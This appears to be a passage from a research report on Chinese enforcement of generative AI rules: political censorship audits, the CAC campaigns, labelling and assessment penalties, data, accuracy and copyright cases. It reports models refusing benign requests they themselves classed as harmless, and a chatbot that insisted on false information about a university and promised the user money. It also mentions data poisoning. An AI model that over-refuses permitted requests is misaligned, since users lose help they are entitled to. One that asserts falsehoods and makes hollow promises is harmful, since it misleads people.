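A provider can avoid the conflict by having its model refuse, since a refusal contains neither banned content nor a false statement. However, the national safety standard limits refusals, which gives providers a reason to have the model give an officially acceptable answer instead. Regulators might not consider such an answer inaccurate, because the standard measures accuracy partly by "mainstream perception".

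Judging by their products, companies seem to put the content ban ahead of the duty to be accurate when the two conflict. But most questions about medicine, law or arithmetic involve no such conflict, and the political tests don't show how strictly regulators enforce accuracy on those questions.

### From outputs back to enforcement

Refusal rates measure how the chatbots that companies have built behave, and regulation is only one possible reason for that behavior. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation causes the models' censorship, and Liu and colleagues give the same caution about their own results.

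Companies may go further than regulators require. The Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. Yet when three of the models were asked to classify such requests, they correctly labelled 95 percent as not mobilising people. Developers may block too much because blocking too little is riskier for them, although Liu and colleagues could not rule out that the refusals were a side effect of general safety training or came from the training data. Pan and Xu also report that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao.

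Strict enforcement can make companies overcautious, because those that fear punishment will block more than the rules require. But how much more they block depends on the company. In Ablove and colleagues' test, Baidu's filters blocked 12 times as many questions as Doubao's, although both companies are subject to the same national rules. The companies more likely chose different methods than received very different treatment from regulators. Doubao, for example, may rely more on the model itself. Refusal rates therefore probably don't measure how strictly the rules are enforced.

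Training data can produce a political slant without any order from a regulator. Fortune (2026) reported on research in which GPT-4o, Claude models and other American systems could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates of 3 to nearly 10 percent. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 23 percent of requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. This gap was much smaller than the one for the Chinese models, but it cannot have come from CAC review, which the American models did not go through.

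Chatbot outputs are equally poor evidence of lax enforcement, because many of these tests used English, foreign servers or downloaded models rather than the mainland services that the Interim Measures cover. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash's frank answer about human rights does not show that the CAC would tolerate the same answer in a Chinese app.

The tests make strict political enforcement more plausible. The gap between Chinese and other models is large, it is widest on the subjects the government suppresses most, and it fits what companies have said about the review before launch. The CAC also reported that companies had improved their political filters during a 2025 campaign, which is some direct evidence of pressure.

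There is almost no comparable evidence on whether enforcement of other obligations is lax. None of these tests measured compliance with the copyright or personal data duties, and no matching set of audits does. Researchers cannot check those duties from a chatbot's answers, and neither can officials who have only a test account. A model that recites a protected passage, for example, may have learned it from a licensed copy.

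China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reported that nine leading Chinese developers had published model-specific safety results for only 31 of 857 models, though they may have run other tests privately.

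## What happens after launch when a provider breaks the other duties?

Chatbot tests cannot check compliance with some duties, so evidence on those has to come from penalties and lawsuits. Regulators have acted against thousands of AI products since 2025, often for reasons other than politics. The penalties easiest to trace to a particular duty are for missing labels and missing security assessments. Disputes over accuracy and copyright have mostly surfaced in court.

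### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The CAC's 2025 Clear and Bright campaign on AI targeted deepfakes, cloned voices and unlabelled content that misled the public. In its first phase, regulators dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025).

The 2026 campaign, which began in April, gave more attention to providers' own failures. Chen and Cash reported for Reuters that its targets included weak security review of models, unregistered models, poor labelling and "AI data poisoning", which means planting false or harmful material where a model will pick it up. The CAC also planned to examine the security of training datasets, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

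| | 2025, first phase | 2026, first phase (July report) | 2026, September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products dealt with | Over 3,500 AI products | Over 14,000 AI products | Over 2,400 websites and apps |
| Items removed | Over 960,000 | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts acted against | Over 3,700 | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| Main targets | Deepfakes, missing labels | Unfiled models, weak filters, data poisoning, missing labels | False information, violence and vulgarity, impersonation, harm to minors |

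The September figures cannot be running totals, because they include fewer removed items than the July figures. They probably cover only the second phase, which focused on how people misused AI. That would explain why the number of products fell while the number of accounts nearly doubled. Xinhua reported that the CAC's September examples included accounts that impersonated public figures and sites whose AI characters produced sexually explicit dialogue.

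The 14,000 products are therefore the best sign that regulators enforce duties on providers after launch. But the CAC did not give separate counts for products that had skipped their filing, lacked labels or had weak filters. It also did not say whether those filters had let through political content or pornography, or what happened to each product. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) reports the figure as removals, but the CAC's verb, 处置, means only "dealt with".

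Regulators also removed nine open-source datasets in the first phase. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), which carries the full statement, gives no reason. Regulators most likely removed them because the data was poisoned or otherwise harmful. The phase targeted data poisoning, the Zhejiang cyberspace office had companies fix safety problems in their training data, and DeepSeek added software to detect malicious samples. The statement does not mention copyright, although The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) lists apps that violate intellectual property among the campaign's targets.

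Some enforcement now happens through app stores. During the first phase, Huawei added a special check of AI filings and labels to its store's review process. A provider without a filing could therefore lose access to customers without appearing on a list of penalties.

### Missing labels and assessments

On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action against three ByteDance products for breaking the labelling rules: the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. Officials summoned the platforms, ordered them to correct the problem and issued warnings. They also penalised the people responsible, but Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details.

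This was a public penalty against one of China's largest AI companies for breaking a duty unrelated to political content, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that regulators ignore everything except politics. The CAC cited the Interim Measures themselves, along with the Cybersecurity Law and the labelling rules, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026).

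However, labelling serves several purposes. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that regulators worry about misinformation and fraud, and that the invisible labels also help to trace responsibility. Officials could use the same metadata to trace the source of a political video.

On 15 September the Cyberspace Administration of China published ten "typical" enforcement cases on network security, data and AI. Local offices ordered nine of the ten offenders to correct their conduct. The table lists the other sanctions.

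| Offender | Breach | Further sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai electronics company | Weak passwords that let attackers alter its website | Fine |
| Beijing app company | Failure to notice malicious code that an employee had planted in its app | Fine; employee referred to police |
| Anhui data company | Security hole that led to the theft of over 2,400 documents | Warning; fines for company and manager |
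| Henan hospital | Medical records at risk; 700 security flaws remaining after an earlier order | Warning; fines for hospital and manager |
| Guangdong software company | Car device that exposed vehicle data and sent personal information unencrypted | Warning |
| Zhejiang running app | Forced collection of unnecessary personal information | Warning |
| Chongqing property company | Over 5,000 face records collected without separate consent | Warning and fine |
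| Shanghai technology company | Excessive collection and unlawful export of personal information | Fine |
| Sichuan AI mini-program | No labels on AI content and no security assessment | Taken offline |
| Jiangsu AI service | No security assessment | Warning; strict treatment of those responsible |

Only the last two offenders were penalised as AI services, and the CAC reported no fine for either. But regulators gave one of them, the Sichuan company, the most drastic sanction on the list by ordering the chatbot and image generator it ran inside WeChat offline. The company had left out both the visible labels and the hidden ones in the files' metadata.

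The Jiangsu company ran two websites that passed users' questions to other companies' models. HexCode, a newsletter on Chinese data law, warned similar businesses in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (2026) not to assume that the model's developer carries all the legal obligations. But it also said that not every product built on another company's model needs its own security assessment.

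In both AI cases, the CAC said that the missing assessment created "content-security risks". The companies were punished for not doing the assessment, rather than for failing its part on copyright or politics. The penalties therefore show that officials enforce the assessment, but little about which of its subjects matter to them.

The CAC had acted on missing assessments before. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* records ten cases from September 2025, including one against a Zhejiang technology company over a missing assessment required for deepfake-type services. In Shanghai, regulators found that several generative AI platforms had skipped their assessments and had gone on to produce pornography and violent content and to violate personal data rights. Some of the companies had to make comprehensive corrections, according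 to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* by the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

### Personal data

The September 2026 cases show that regulators do enforce China's personal data law, sometimes with fines. HexCode called the Chongqing case the first it had seen under the article on facial recognition in public places. But none of the companies penalised for mishandling personal information in these cases was penalised as a chatbot provider, and the CAC did not publish the size of any fine.

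The case closest to AI training came in September 2025. A company that supplied training data to AI developers had processed biometric data, such as images of faces, without first assessing the effect on people's privacy. Local authorities ordered it to correct its practices, MLex (2025) reported. The notice came from an information centre under the police.

That company sold data and was not a chatbot provider. It was penalised for skipping an assessment, which is easier to prove than whether thousands of people had consented to the use of their faces. Still, the case gives regulators a way to regulate training data by acting against its suppliers.

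### False information and model errors

Chinese authorities often punish people for spreading false information made with AI, but most of these cases don't enforce a chatbot provider's duty to make its output accurate. Merits & Tree's June 2026 bulletin lists five cases from Shanxi in which people used AI to make and spread rumours, and another in which someone used AI-generated videos of police interviews to attract customers. The offenders were users who published falsehoods, and the tools they used might have worked as intended.

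A Beijing court likewise held the user responsible in a civil case. The user had published AI-generated videos claiming that a dead livestreaming host had depended on pills and alcohol to work. In March 2026 the court ordered the user to apologise and pay compensation to the host's agency, according to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026). The court held that users must verify AI-generated content before publishing it.

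The clearest test of a provider's own duty is a lawsuit that Merits & Tree listed in January 2026 as China's first over an AI hallucination. A man asked a chatbot about a university, and it gave him false information about the campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it proved wrong. He sued the provider in the Hangzhou Internet Court for 9,999 yuan and lost.

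The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company, because an AI system cannot make a legal commitment. It also treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the ordinary rule for services applied and the man had to prove that the company was at fault and that the error had caused him a loss. Product liability would not have required him to prove fault. The court found that the company had warned users about mistakes and used accepted techniques to reduce them, and that he had not proved any loss.

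The judges also said that providers must screen strictly for content that the law forbids but do not have to guarantee that every other answer is correct. This matches Article 4, which separates the content ban from the duty on accuracy. The company had met the weaker duty on accuracy, so the court was not excusing a violation.

### Copyright in the courts

Several of the leading copyright cases concern Ultraman, a Japanese superhero whose Chinese licensee has sued AI companies over generated pictures. In the Guangzhou case that Ding describes, decided in February 2024, the defendant's website produced images of the character on request. The court faulted the company for having no complaint channel, no warning about infringement and no labels on its images. It ordered the company to prevent further infringing images and pay 10,000 yuan. The court rejected the licensee's request to have Ultraman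 removed from the training data, because the company used another firm's model and had not trained it.

In a second case, in Hangzhou, users of a platform trained small add-on models on pictures of Ultraman and shared the models there. The courts held the platform liable for helping its users infringe, because it should have known what they were doing, and awarded 30,000 yuan.

The Hangzhou court was much more lenient about training. It reasoned that training generally uses earlier works to learn patterns and keeps them only temporarily, without showing them to the public. Training could therefore be fair use unless there was evidence that the developer aimed to reproduce the original expression, interfered with the work's normal use or unreasonably harmed its owner. *AI 纠纷解决（二）* (叶, 赵 and 陆, 2026), a review by lawyers at Han Kun, quotes the court as favouring a "relatively relaxed and inclusive"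 standard for training in order to promote generative AI.

A Shanghai court took a stricter view in a case over Medusa, a character from the fantasy series *Battle Through the Heavens*. It found that the defendant had reproduced the character's original features for commercial purposes when selecting the training images and when training and releasing the model, and that this infringed the owner's rights to copy the work and distribute it online. 叶 and colleagues conclude that Chinese courts have no settled rule on training. The Copyright Law's list of permitted uses does not include training AI models.

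The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. A general model may learn from pictures of Ultraman among millions of others, while a model built to draw Medusa is meant to reproduce her. The Hangzhou court's test leaves room for liability with the second kind of model.

Data owners can also sue for unfair competition, and the awards may be far larger. 叶 and colleagues describe a Shenzhen case in which the defendant used AI tools to scrape trading data from a simulated stock-market platform and sold its own members a service that copied the trades. The court awarded 19.5 million yuan, 650 times the award in the Hangzhou Ultraman case. The case shows that taking data can be expensive when the resulting service replaces the original business, though the defendant was not a chatbot provider.

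Not every dispute reaches a court. ByteDance released its video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and users soon shared clips of characters such as Spider-Man and Darth Vader. Disney and Paramount Skydance sent ByteDance cease-and-desist letters. Within days, the company promised better safeguards, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, then sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company, accusing ByteDance of "pervasive and widespread infringement", according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

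About ten weeks later the CAC penalised ByteDance, but for a labelling breach. None of the regulatory penalties described above was imposed on a model provider for an inaccurate answer, an unlicensed training set or a copyright violation. Regulators have enforced some commercial duties, though. In February 2026 the market regulator published five cases of unfair competition involving AI, according to Merits & Tree.

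### Why enforcement might be uneven

Angela Huyue Zhang argues that strategic leniency could give Chinese AI companies a short-term advantage over American and European rivals, at the risk of accidents that regulators would be too slow to prevent. The Hangzhou court's reasoning about training directly supports her explanation, because the judges cited the industry's growth as a reason for leniency. So does a 2025 speech by Du Changhui, a vice-president of the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, who favoured easier access to data during training and stronger protection of rights once a model produces output.

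The campaigns fit Zhang's account less well. If regulators mainly wanted to spare the industry, they had little reason to criticise ByteDance publicly or act against 14,000 products. She could reply that a warning does ByteDance almost no harm and that the other targets may have been mostly small operators. But the mild sanctions are weak evidence of leniency, because the Interim Measures provide no fines of their own.

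The priority given to political content explains the review before launch better than the penalties after it. The published cases are much more often about pornography, impersonation and missing labels than about chatbots that criticised the Party. The first criminal conviction of an AI provider over its content, which was under appeal in January 2026, concerned obscene material. But effective political control would also leave few political cases to publish, because companies block most political answers themselves and the CAC has good reason not to publicise the ones that get through.

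Ease of checking matters after launch too. An inspector can quickly see whether an image has a label or a service has completed its filing, but not whether a company made too little effort to prevent errors. This explains well the number of labelling and assessment cases and the lack of accuracy cases. It explains copyright in output less well, because that is also fairly easy to check. An official could ask an image generator for Ultraman, and although the official would still need to know whether the company had a licence, the copyright owner could confirm that in one letter.

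For copyright, the more convincing explanation is that officials leave most disputes to the owners, who know their own works and can collect damages. 叶 and colleagues divide providers' risks similarly, treating copyright as a matter for civil suits but warning of severe administrative penalties for missing labels and for pornographic or political content. This division is partly the officials' choice, because Chinese copyright law lets them fine infringers whose conduct harms the public interest, and the copyright authorities have run campaigns against online piracy for years. Private suits are also a poor substitute for regulation when each victim loses little, as in the case of the man misled about a university.

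All these explanations rest on published penalties. Regulators may also have privately warned companies about pirated books, careless medical answers or political content. Outsiders can't count those warnings, which could make the gap either smaller or larger. Companies can still learn from the CAC's "typical" cases which failings to fix first, even though the cases are not a random sample. An AI company reading them in September 2026 would have checked its labels and security assessment before its training data licences.
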